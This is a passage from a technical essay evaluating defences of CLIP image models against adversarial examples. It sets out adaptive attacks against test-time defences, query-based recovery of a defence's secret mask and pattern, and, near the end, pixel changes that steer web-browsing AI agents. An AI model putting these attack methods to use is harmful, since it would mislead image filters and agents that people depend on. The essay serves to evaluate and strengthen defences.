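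An informed attack on ReACT-CLIP should also be fairly easy to write. The defence embeds a few noisy and slightly distorted copies of the image and combines the results with published formulas. It doesn't run a counterattack, so the attacker has no inner optimisation to imitate. An attacker can average over the noise with EOT and replace the gate with a smooth curve, as Lure does. Malik and colleagues released the code, so an attacker wouldn't have to rebuild the defence.

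CSR should be even easier to attack, because its published procedure uses no random numbers. It applies a fixed blur, compares the similarity of two embeddings with a threshold of 0.85, and takes three gradient steps from a fixed starting point. An attacker can therefore compute exactly what CSR will do to any image.

Nie and colleagues do have an argument that an attack will find it hard to look normal to CSR. Let *P* be the operation that keeps only an image's fine detail, and *J* the table of how strongly each pixel value affects the embedding. Blurring an image *x* then moves its embedding by about *JPx*, and the penalty for looking suspicious is ½‖*JPx*‖². They assume that an effective attack *δ* consists almost entirely of fine detail. The direction that reduces the penalty then has an inner product with the attack of about

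−‖*JPδ*‖²,

which is negative. Whatever makes the image look less suspicious also weakens the attack.

The calculation shows that the two goals conflict near a standard attack, but an image within the budget might still satisfy both, and the attacker needs a similarity of only 0.85. Yu and colleagues measured a similar conflict between the two tests in their 2019 detector, and attackers later found images that passed both. The argument also doesn't apply to a version of Lure in which the attacker would let CSR detect the image and aim for a wrong label after the correction.

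Nie and colleagues came closest to an informed test when they chose an attack that violated CSR's assumption. It altered the colours of the whole image instead of adding fine detail. CSR's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 3.7%, barely above the 2.2% of CLIP alone, while TTC scored 6.4%. These figures can't be compared directly with the others because the colour attack isn't limited to small changes in each pixel. But an attacker who had read the paper would know to try a colour attack.

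Their tests also appear to favour the rival defences by mistakenly giving the attacker too little knowledge of them. TeCoA, one of the adversarially finetuned CLIP models, scored 63.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 63.8% under attack. On aircraft images it scored higher under attack (7.9%) than on clean images (5.2%). Malik and colleagues found that an attack at the same budget cut TeCoA's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 64.68% to 33.65%, and that one at 4/255 cut it to 0.61%. The likeliest explanation is that Nie and colleagues made their attack images against ordinary CLIP and then tested TeCoA on them, so the attacker never used TeCoA's weights, which are its only protection.

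A good detection rate does not show how a defence would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Nie and colleagues report a detection score above 0.95 on 15 datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) also evaluates a CLIP defence partly with detection curves, on 16 datasets. Such scores and curves compare clean images with one set of attacked images, and an attacker who changes method produces a different set. ATAC's score was nearly 1 before its designers ran Lure.

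### The assumption that CLIP-MAD attacks

The ICML paper *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* reports the broadest attack so far. It concludes that the reported robustness of six recent test-time defences for CLIP is substantially overestimated, and that they fail under basic adaptive attacks. It also identifies a weakness they share. Each defence decides whether to keep or change the static model's answer based on a measurement that supposedly separates clean images from attacked ones.

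TTC, ATAC and CSR all fit this description. Their designers chose the measurements by looking at images from standard attacks, which aren't designed to produce images that match clean ones on those measurements.

The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD (short for "Manipulating Assumed Difference"), gives the attacker that reason. It produces adversarial images outside the range the defence is designed for, and can be combined with existing attacks to strengthen them. It also avoids computing gradients through the whole defence. The slowest part of an informed attack on TTC is working out how the counterattack responds to each change in the image, and an attacker who only needs to control the measurement can presumably skip much of this. In experiments on 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD markedly reduced the robustness of a range of test-time defences.

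The paper's abstract doesn't include the names of the six defences or their accuracies, so it can't count as a direct test of FPT-Noise. The case against FPT-Noise is inferred from its design and from what happened to similar defences.

Part of that inference is strong, because FPT-Noise depends on the kind of measurement that CLIP-MAD manipulates and uses a version of TTC's counterattack as its correction. Lure defeated TTC with the counterattack still switched on, so better detection alone would not have stopped it. An attacker could use the same plan against FPT-Noise by raising the two-noise measurement instead of lowering TTC's drift.

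Other differences could help FPT-Noise. Its main results are for a budget of 1/255, a quarter of Lure's 4/255, and an attacker with the smaller budget may find fewer images that remain misclassified after the counterattack. Unlike TTC, FPT-Noise also ends by averaging over flipped and cropped copies, which may add some robustness.

FPT-Noise would therefore probably lose much of its 55% to 57% accuracy to an informed attacker, but the losses of TTC and ATAC at 4/255 do not reliably show how much. A direct test would run both Lure and Avoid at 1/255, average over the noise and any random crops, and continue until extra steps stopped lowering the accuracy. It would also need to include attacks that aim at a wrong label, since ATAC lost 46 points to one even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

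## Could the threshold or the noise serve as a key?

A defender who accepts Kerckhoffs's principle might publish how a detector works and keep only its settings secret, using the threshold and the noise strengths as the key. Deng and colleagues published the settings they chose for FPT-Noise, but anyone who uses the defence could pick new ones.

### Counting the possible thresholds

The defender can replace a threshold in a second, as with a good key, but there are very few thresholds to choose from. If the threshold lies between 0 and 1 and the defender sets it to two decimals, there are 100 possible values, or about 6.6 bits. Even Crypto-1's short 48-bit key has nearly three trillion times as many possible values.

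Most of the 100 values are also useless to the defender. When Xing and colleagues lowered TTC's threshold from 0.20 to 0.10, its robust accuracy fell by more than half, and when they raised it to 0.30, its clean accuracy fell by more than five points. A defender who stays between 0.15 and 0.25 has eleven values left. Hiding other settings, such as the noise strengths, makes the key a little harder to guess. The third row of the table assumes five independent settings, which is generous to the defender.

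| Secret | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 0.15 to 0.25, to two decimals | 11 | 3.5 |
| Threshold from 0 to 1, to two decimals | 100 | 6.6 |
| Five settings with ten usable values each | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| Crypto-1 key | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 48 |

Adding decimals to the threshold wouldn't make it a better key, because thresholds of 0.2037 and 0.20 give the same result for almost every image. An attacker who guesses 0.22 when the threshold is 0.20 has a nearly perfect copy of the detector, whereas a good cipher produces nonsense if even one bit of the key is wrong.

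The attacker may not have to guess the threshold. Suppose a defender hides FPT-Noise's threshold somewhere between 0.25 and 0.40. An attacker who follows the Lure plan and raises the two-noise measurement to 0.50 triggers the full counterattack wherever the threshold lies. Its exact value affects only the multiplier on the starting noise, which would be between 1.11 and 1.28. To avoid the counterattack, an attacker can instead aim for the measurement of a typical clean photograph, which the defender has to treat gently. Attacks that copied ordinary scores beat the 2019 detector of Roth and colleagues without using its threshold.

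### Learning a hidden setting from the answers

An attacker who does want the exact threshold can search for it by sending images to the system. TTC, for example, counterattacks an image if its drift is below the threshold. The attacker has CLIP, so they can measure an image's drift and work out what scores to expect with and without a counterattack. They might first submit an image with a drift of 0.50. If the scores match those expected with a counterattack, the threshold is above 0.50. Otherwise, it is 0.50 or lower. Each later image can halve the remaining range, so seven clear answers are enough to pick out one value from 100.

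In practice, the attacker would need more queries. The drift changes with each draw of noise, so the attacker would have to repeat queries near the threshold, and would learn less from a system that returns only a label than from one that returns scores. But the search would still be over 100 values.

Researchers have recovered a different kind of hidden setting with great precision. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, went after *λ*, a number that many training algorithms use to balance two aims: fitting the data and keeping the model simple. Companies that train models for customers may treat it as a trade secret, because finding a good value takes a lot of computing. Training looks for the weights *w* that minimise

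*L*(*w*) + *λR*(*w*),

where *L* measures the errors on the training data and *R* penalises complicated models. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇*L*(*w*) + *λ*∇*R*(*w*) = 0.

This gives one equation for each weight, and *λ* is the only unknown. If a model has two weights and the gradients are (−2, −4) for *L* and (1, 2) for *R*, then *λ* must be 2. Real training stops slightly short of the minimum, so no single *λ* satisfies every equation exactly. Wang and Gong used the value that gave the best overall fit.

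Their attacker knows the training data and the algorithm, and either has the weights or steals them first. For several regression methods, the attack's estimates of *λ* were off by less than one part in 10,000. They also tested it on Amazon Machine Learning, which revealed neither the weights nor *λ*. They trained a model there on 3% of a dataset, used 200 queries to recover its weights with an existing attack, computed *λ*, and had Amazon train on the full dataset with that value. This cost $0.16, while letting Amazon find *λ* on the full dataset cost $1.02. Accuracy was only 0.92% lower in relative terms.

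Rounding the weights before release protected some methods much better than others. With the weights rounded to one decimal place, the attack's error for LASSO was still below about one part in 1,000.

This attack wouldn't work on a CLIP detector's threshold, because *λ* shapes the weights during training, whereas the threshold affects only the system's answers. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) describe a closer parallel in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. An attacker who can only query a model may still infer what it does to images before classifying them, and can then imitate those steps. They make an exception for a defender who keeps changing the range of random choices. A CLIP defender could change the noise settings every day, but would have to keep choosing from the same few that work.

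### Fresh noise

The random noise draws are a better secret than the noise settings, because nobody can predict the next draw. But an attacker who knows the noise distribution can average over many draws with expectation over transformation (EOT).

Gao and colleagues found that attackers often don't need the averaging. They attacked five random defences that earlier attackers had broken with EOT, but used one draw per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps. Their attacks succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. Against the noise detector of Roth and colleagues, the earlier attack had used 100 steps with 40 draws each and always succeeded. An attack using 4,000 steps with one draw each, and so the same number of gradients, succeeded 96.1% of the time. Over many small steps, the errors from individual draws largely cancel out. An attack on FPT-Noise might therefore need far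 fewer than 100 draws per step.

Stronger noise makes averaging worthwhile. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the full pixel range and tried to get ImageNet photographs classified under specific wrong labels. Using 1,000 gradients in total, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged gradients over ten noise draws at each of 100 steps, and 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps without averaging.

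A model can't classify such noisy images well unless its owner trains it on them, and that training removes much of the protection. Gao and colleagues show why with a very simple problem. Each "image" is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds noise with an average of 1. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move each number by 0.5, their formulas give:

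| Version | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The noise lowers the share of all cases that the classifier gets right under attack. It seems to help in the third column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, only because the classifier now gets many of the harder cases wrong before any attack. As the defender recovers clean accuracy, the apparent protection disappears, and a majority vote over enough draws gives the same predictions as the undefended classifier.

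The same trade-off appeared on photographs with BaRT, a defence that applied up to six random transformations to each image. After the model was retrained on transformed images, its clean accuracy rose above 90%, but so did the attack's success rate, to nearly 100%.

This fits the finding that weak noise barely affects CLIP and does not protect it on its own. TTC and FPT-Noise use noise mainly to measure drift and to start the counterattack, and neither use requires the noise to be secret.

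Randomness also helps an attacker who resubmits the same image, because a 5% chance of fooling the defence on each random draw becomes a 64% chance of fooling it at least once in 20 draws. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust defence. In its experiments, fixed versions of random defences were no less robust than the originals.

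A defender could build a noise defence with a proper key by choosing a random 128-bit number and computing the noise for each image from that number and the image's pixels. The key would be small, random and easy to replace, and resubmitting the same image would always give the same result. But an adversarial image that works for most draws of noise would also work for most keys, so the attacker wouldn't need to know the key.

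### Images scrambled with a secret key

Some researchers have tried to build defences in which attacks fail without the key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) follows Kerckhoffs's principle in assuming that the attacker knows the defence and the classifier but not the key. Its method rearranges an image's pixels in a secret order and trains the classifier on rearranged images. A follow-up, *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), describes the aim as giving the defender an information advantage while preserving as much as possible of what the classifier needs.

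The second half of that aim is difficult, because shuffling a whole picture destroys the shapes in it. So AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, left small blocks in place and scrambled the contents of each in the same way. A block of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 colour values, which have about 2²⁰³ possible arrangements. Their other two methods use the key to choose half of the 48 positions. One inverts the brightness there, and the other encrypts the values with a method called FFX. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with PGD at a budget of 8/255.

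| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the whole image | 65.16% | 62.63% |
| FFX in blocks of 4 by 4 | 92.30% | 91.48% |
| A fast form of adversarial training | 83.80% | 46.44% |

The same network without a defence was 95.45% accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, accuracy was only 9.99% with whole-image shuffling, while FFX scored 72.18% on clean images and 71.43% under attack.

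The comparison with adversarial training is uneven, because adversarial training has no secret and its attacker knew everything. The attacker of the keyed models had the weights and the algorithm but had to guess the key. AprilPyone and Kiya also tried adaptive attacks, including one that averaged over 30 guessed keys, and reported that the keyed defence withstood them.

Experiments with brightness inversion show that the number of keys is a poor measure of this kind of security. Blocks of 4 by 4 allow about 2⁴⁵ keys, and PGD with a wrong key succeeded 4.64% of the time. Blocks of 16 by 16 allow about 2⁷⁶³ keys, but the same attack succeeded 98.98% of the time. With the larger blocks, the attacker didn't need the right key, because changes made with a wrong one worked almost as well.

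Replacing the key also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to learn the new scrambling. For CIFAR-10, that meant 200 passes through the training data.

Later attacks did much better. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, acknowledge that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the 2020 defence. They credit the finding to another team, which proposed its own keyed defence in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022). That defence fits a small neural network to each image and uses a private key to turn the result into the classifier's input.

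### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, presented at a leading security conference in 2023, has a much larger secret than any threshold. It covers part of each image with a secret pattern, using a secret mask to choose the pixels. The designers train the model to label ordinary images correctly and to mislabel covered images according to a secret rule, which might turn every 3 into a 7. To classify an image, the system adds the pattern, runs the model and reverses the rule. An attack on the public model shouldn't work on the covered image, and the designers claimed a robustness of 98%. They argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get the secret.

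Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three parts of the secret without hacking anything. The attacker in the designers' own threat model has the public model and can see the scores that the defended system returns. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, the attack went as follows:

1. **The mask.** Submit a black image, then 784 copies with a different pixel lit in each. If lighting a pixel leaves the scores unchanged, the mask covers that pixel.
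2. **The rule for the labels.** On the public model, see which wrong label is easiest to reach from each digit. Training has made the switch from 3 to 7 unusually easy, so it stands out. This step needs no queries.
3. **The pattern.** Adjust a guessed pattern until the public model reproduces the defended system's scores. This step can reuse the answers from step 1.

Carlini tested each step on 100 models with different secrets and recovered the secret perfectly every time. He then used the secret to attack the designers' own models, changing each pixel by at most a quarter of its range. The models gave the wrong label he had chosen 92% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 0%. The designers acknowledged the break. GPT-4 wrote all the code from Carlini's instructions.

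The mask alone had up to 2⁷⁸⁴ possibilities, far too many to try. But an attacker could work out each pixel separately, so 785 queries were enough. Cipher designers try to prevent this by making every part of the output depend on every part of the key. AI-Guardian's designers had never tried to extract the secret by querying the system. They also never defined the set of possible keys, and only advised users to try different patterns.

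Returning only labels would have blocked this simple form of the first step. TTC and FPT-Noise have much less to keep secret than AI-Guardian did, and a single threshold can't be made to depend on many bits.

### A newer keyed design

MaungMaung and colleagues reduced the training needed to replace a key. They started with a public model that processes an image in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. For each key, they scrambled the blocks and retrained only the model's first and last layers, for one pass through ImageNet. Their defence holds five keys and picks one at random for each image. The attacker knows everything except the keys and the retrained layers, so the secret includes weights as well as keys.

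This defence had a clean accuracy of 71.55% on ImageNet, down from 80.15% for the original model. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, its accuracy was 64.74% on images made against the original public model and 70.05% on images made against a copy that the attacker had retrained with a guessed key. The paper reports 66.95% and 10.06% for the 2020 defence, so the new design appears to be a large improvement.

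But the attacker who knew about the new defence did less damage than the one who ignored it, which is one of the warning signs that Carlini and colleagues list. The lower figure, 64.74%, is therefore the better estimate, though it is still only an upper bound. In another test, the attacker averaged over several keyed copies of the model. The success rate rose from 8.46% with one copy to 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five, the most tested. MaungMaung and colleagues themselves call for more evaluation against adaptive attacks.

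One could try the same design on CLIP, since the versions used in the main tests of TTC and FPT-Noise also read images in blocks. This would give the defence a real key, but the owner would have to retrain part of CLIP for each new key, and test-time defences were attractive mainly because they avoided retraining. Retraining on one dataset could also make CLIP worse at recognising classes outside that dataset.

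## Defences that keep their strength when published: adversarial training and randomised smoothing

An owner willing to retrain CLIP can do without a key. A cipher needs one because its users have to read messages that the enemy can't, but a classifier only has to give everyone the right answer. Two kinds of defence have kept most of their strength against attackers who know everything about them. Adversarial training teaches the model to classify attacked images correctly. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Both lower accuracy on clean images and need a lot of computing.

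### Adversarial training

Adversarial training treats defence as a contest between the model and an attacker. Let *f*_θ be a model with weights *θ*, and *ε* the attack budget. Training looks for

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change *δ* that does the most damage to the image *x*. The outer minimum is the defender's: find weights that keep even that damage small. In practice, the designer repeats three steps:

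1. Take a batch of training images and run a few steps of PGD on each, using the model's current weights.
2. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images.
3. Go on to the next batch, and attack the new weights.

After adversarial training, the whole defence is in the weights. The model adds no noise at test time and has no gate, so the static model and the deployed model are the same. An attacker who has the weights is therefore an informed attacker. He can run PGD on the model, but the designer used PGD throughout training to help the model resist such attacks.

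The designer can only approximate the inner maximum, so a better attack may still fool the model more often than the one used in training. The public leaderboard RobustBench gives an idea of how much more often, because it lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each model, using either AutoAttack or an attack made for that model. Its newest entries date from 2024.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
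|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| | Mądry and colleagues' model of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | leading model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| | an early model of 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| | leading model | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The 2018 model has been public for years, and attackers still can't get its accuracy below 44%. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% for a 2020 model, which AutoAttack reduced to 53.42%. That loss is small compared with the nine-tenths that TTC lost. Progress has required a lot of data, though. Even with 300 million synthetic images added to its training data, the leading CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked images.

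The ImageNet figures come from the *RobustBench* software package. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set out its entry rules in the paper of the same name. A model must generally have usable gradients, involve no randomness, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. They argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. TTC and FPT-Noise break the second and third rules, so they couldn't enter.

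Even within the rules, an addition to a trained model can appear more effective than it is. MeanSparse, applied to the leading CIFAR-10 model, raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get through the added step then reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original model. On another model, MeanSparse appeared to increase accuracy by one point but actually reduced it by two.

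### Robust versions of CLIP

CLIP poses an extra problem because its users expect it to recognise classes that nobody chose in advance. TeCoA, the first adversarially finetuned version, takes the pretrained CLIP and trains its image encoder to match each attacked ImageNet photograph to the text of its true class, out of the dataset's 1,000 classes.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out that this loss ignores all other text, so finetuning can distort what CLIP has learned about everything else. In their tests, TeCoA finetuning at 2/255 raised CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%.

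Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or text. If *φ*₀ is the original image encoder and *φ* the one in training, the loss for an image *x* is

max over ‖*z* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε* of ‖*φ*(*z*) − *φ*₀(*x*)‖².

FARE's attacker looks for the image *z* whose embedding lies furthest from the original embedding of *x*, and training pulls the embedding of *z* back. Xing and colleagues borrowed the same distance for TTC's counterattack, but there the defender pushes the embedding away. FARE's loss also helps explain why drift no longer separates clean images from attacked ones on this model.

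Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that CLIP's similarity scores change little if finetuning moves an image's embedding only slightly. If the embedding moves by a distance *d*, its similarity to any text changes by at most 2*d* divided by the embedding's length. For an embedding of length 10 that moves by 0.02, the limit is 0.004. A picture with similarities of 0.27 to "cat" and 0.26 to "dog" would still be labelled "cat", because the similarities would be 0.266 and 0.264 in the worst case.

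FARE needs only two passes through ImageNet, which take about 0.2% of the computing used to train CLIP. DeltaCLIP needed far more. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Double Visual Defense* that finetuning on ImageNet alone made the earlier models overfit, so they trained DeltaCLIP from scratch on attacked images from the web. They estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computing of ordinary training. To reduce this, they began with small images and two-step attacks, and used full-sized images and four-step attacks only for the last 128 million of nearly six billion training samples. The run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

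Wang and colleagues compared the models by attacking each one directly at a budget of 4/255, using the two self-tuning versions of PGD from AutoAttack and 1,000 images per dataset. TeCoA and FARE are the versions trained at 4/255. The last two columns are plain averages over nine datasets, including CIFAR-10, StanfordCars and EuroSAT.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Nine others, clean | Nine others, attacked |
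|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| DeltaCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

DeltaCLIP seems to avoid most of the usual loss of clean accuracy, but the comparison favours it. It is larger than the other models and was trained on different images, with extra machine-written captions, so one can't tell how much of the gain comes from adversarial training. Results also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Under attack, DeltaCLIP scored 88.0% on StanfordCars, compared with 12.7% for FARE, but on EuroSAT it scored 5.0%, less than either finetuned model.

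A model's score can also hold up under attack because its output barely depends on the image. In the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE scored 50.0% on clean images from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, and 50.2% under attack. It was probably giving nearly every image the same label, which no attack could change. FARE's small lead over TeCoA at 4/255, 32.4% to 31.9% over the 13 datasets, disappears without PCAM.

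The protection also depends on the budget used in training. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA's designers originally trained it only against two-step attacks at 1/255, and later researchers got better results with ten steps. Wang and colleagues attacked LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP's image encoder to answer questions about pictures, to try to make it produce sentences they had chosen. At 4/255 the attack always worked with ordinary CLIP and never with TeCoA or FARE. At 16/255 it worked 27% of the time with TeCoA and 65% with FARE.

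Researchers are still trying to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a finetuning method that limits how far each image's embedding may move, setting each image's limit according to how CLIP's original text encoder responds. Malik and colleagues say they work on test-time defences because adversarial training still requires extra computing and lowers clean accuracy.

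### Which figures can be compared

In tests by Deng and colleagues, FPT-Noise scored twice as high as FARE under AutoAttack, but only the attack on FARE targeted the model in use.

An experiment by Schlarmann and colleagues shows how much this matters. They had LLaVA caption photographs using each of three image encoders, and attacked the photographs in two ways at 4/255. The table gives a standard score for how well the captions match human-written ones, where higher is better.

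| LLaVA's image encoder | Clean images | Images made to fool LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | Images made to fool the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 95.7 | 35.3 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

FARE appears invulnerable to an attacker who didn't know about the new encoder, but it lost 60% of its score against one who did. The attacked scores come from a sample of 500 images, which is probably why some are higher than the clean ones. The main results for TTC and FPT-Noise belong in the third column, and those for TeCoA, FARE and DeltaCLIP in the fourth.

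DeltaCLIP's average of 56.3% is almost the same as FPT-Noise's 56.86%, but DeltaCLIP faced an attacker with the right weights and four times the budget. The closest to a fair comparison is between TTC and FARE at 4/255. The Lure attack, designed with knowledge of TTC, reduced TTC's accuracy to about 1%. FARE kept about 24% at that budget, although on a larger model and different datasets.

### Randomised smoothing

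Adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is robust, so a better attack might still succeed where others have failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to rule that out for a limited range of changes to the input.

Take any classifier *f*, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to an image many times. The smoothed classifier gives the label that *f* chooses most often. Suppose that *f* chooses the top class with probability *p*₁ and the runner-up with probability *p*₂. Then no change to the image shorter than

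*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. The length of a change is its L2 norm: square the change to every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.

For example, suppose *σ* is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and *f* chooses "dog" for 90% of the noisy copies and "cat" for the other 10%. Then *R* is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

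The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced those percentages. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and *f* labels 90% of the cloud "dog". An attacker who moves the image moves the whole cloud. He lowers the share of "dog" most if the "cat" region is everything beyond a flat boundary and he moves straight towards it. In that case, a change of length 0.16 reduces the share to 74%, and a change of 0.32 reduces it to 50%.

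The theorem holds for any *f*, whatever the attacker knows. An attacker with the weights, the noise level and unlimited time can average over the noise with EOT, but still won't find a change shorter than *R* that works, because none exists. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without more information about *f*.

Nobody can compute *p*₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower limit. The guarantee has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The estimate took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Classifying a photograph without computing its radius took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker could make images that produce near-ties, which would cause refusals but hardly ever a wrong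 label.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The attacks on CLIP limit the change to each pixel value, while the smoothing guarantee limits the total length. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every one of them by 1/255 gives a length of

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52.

The radius of 0.32 in the example is about a fifth of that. It covers an attacker who changes any 6,600 values, about 4% of the image, by one level each, but not one who changes every value. With noise of 0.25, a radius of 1.52 would require *f* to give the right label on all but about one in a billion noisy copies.

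Stronger noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, after training their network on noisy images:

| Guaranteed radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with guarantee | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A guarantee against every attack at 1/255 therefore holds for between 19% and 37% of the photographs. At 4/255 the length is 6.09, twice the largest radius in the table. These figures slightly understate the protection, because a radius of 1.52 also covers changes that no 1/255 attacker could make, such as raising one colour channel of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum.

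Other methods directly guarantee robustness to changes of a limited size in each pixel, but they too lose a lot of clean accuracy. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. The best known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the leading model.

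The theorem applies to CLIP as it stands, since CLIP picks a label from a list, but noise reduces CLIP's accuracy. In tests by Malik and colleagues, uniform noise with a standard deviation of only 0.11 lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by about ten points. An owner who wanted to use a standard deviation of 0.25 would probably have to train CLIP on noisy images first.

Models that answer in sentences are harder to smooth, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so their votes can't be counted directly. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend the theory to these models by using an "oracle" classifier to compare the answers, provided that its error rate is limited. They also show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies are enough, with little loss. This is plausible given the formula of Cohen and colleagues, which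 guarantees a radius of 3.8*σ* with 100,000 copies and 2.5*σ* with 1,000 if every copy gets the same label.

### Two uses of noise

In the simple example of Gao and colleagues, a majority vote over noisy copies added no robustness. Cohen and colleagues proved the same for every linear classifier with two classes: smoothing leaves it unchanged, and the formula gives its true distance from the boundary. But neural networks have far more irregular boundaries, and the vote does change their answers. The vote makes the smoothed classifier robust, and keeping the individual draws secret adds no robustness.

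TTC and FPT-Noise also add noise of a published strength, but they use it to recognise attacked images, and the evidence for them covers only images produced by standard attacks. The smoothing theorem applies to every image within the radius, regardless of the attack used to make it.

The noise in the two CLIP defences is also far too weak to support such a guarantee. TTC's noise of up to 4/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.009. Smoothing CLIP with Gaussian noise of that strength would guarantee a radius of only about 0.035, even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image got the same label. That radius is 2% of the length of a change of 1/255 to every pixel value. With noise as strong as the 32/255 that FPT-Noise uses for its second measurement, the radius would be about 18% of that length.

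## Is it fair to assume that the attacker knows?

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing reduce accuracy and require more computation. The owner of a system built on CLIP who expects only uninformed attackers could avoid most of these drawbacks with a test-time defence such as TTC or FPT-Noise. Whether that choice is reasonable depends on who would attack the system and how much effort they would make.

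### Who would want to fool CLIP

Malik and colleagues note that developers often freeze CLIP's encoders, leaving the weights unchanged, and build other systems on top of them, including image search, object detection, segmentation (outlining each object in a picture) and larger multimodal models such as LLaVA. One altered image can therefore mislead several applications that share an encoder.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes several people with a motive to fool image classifiers. Spammers put their advertisements in pictures to get past email filters. Pirates stream boxing matches that a copyright filter should block, and harassers post compromising photographs of their victims. A filter against any of them could use CLIP.

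AI agents that browse the web by looking at pages are a newer target. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which imperceptible changes to fewer than 5% of a page's pixels misled them 67% of the time. Letting the agents reflect or search for longer made some of them easier to attack. A dishonest seller might use changes like these to steer a shopping agent towards a product.

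### Attackers who can't see the defence

In both of their 2026 papers, Malik and colleagues defend the uninformed attacker as the realistic one. Their argument has three steps:

1. Attackers can download CLIP's weights and compute its gradients.
2. They can't see what a particular user has added to CLIP.
3. They will therefore make their images against CLIP alone.

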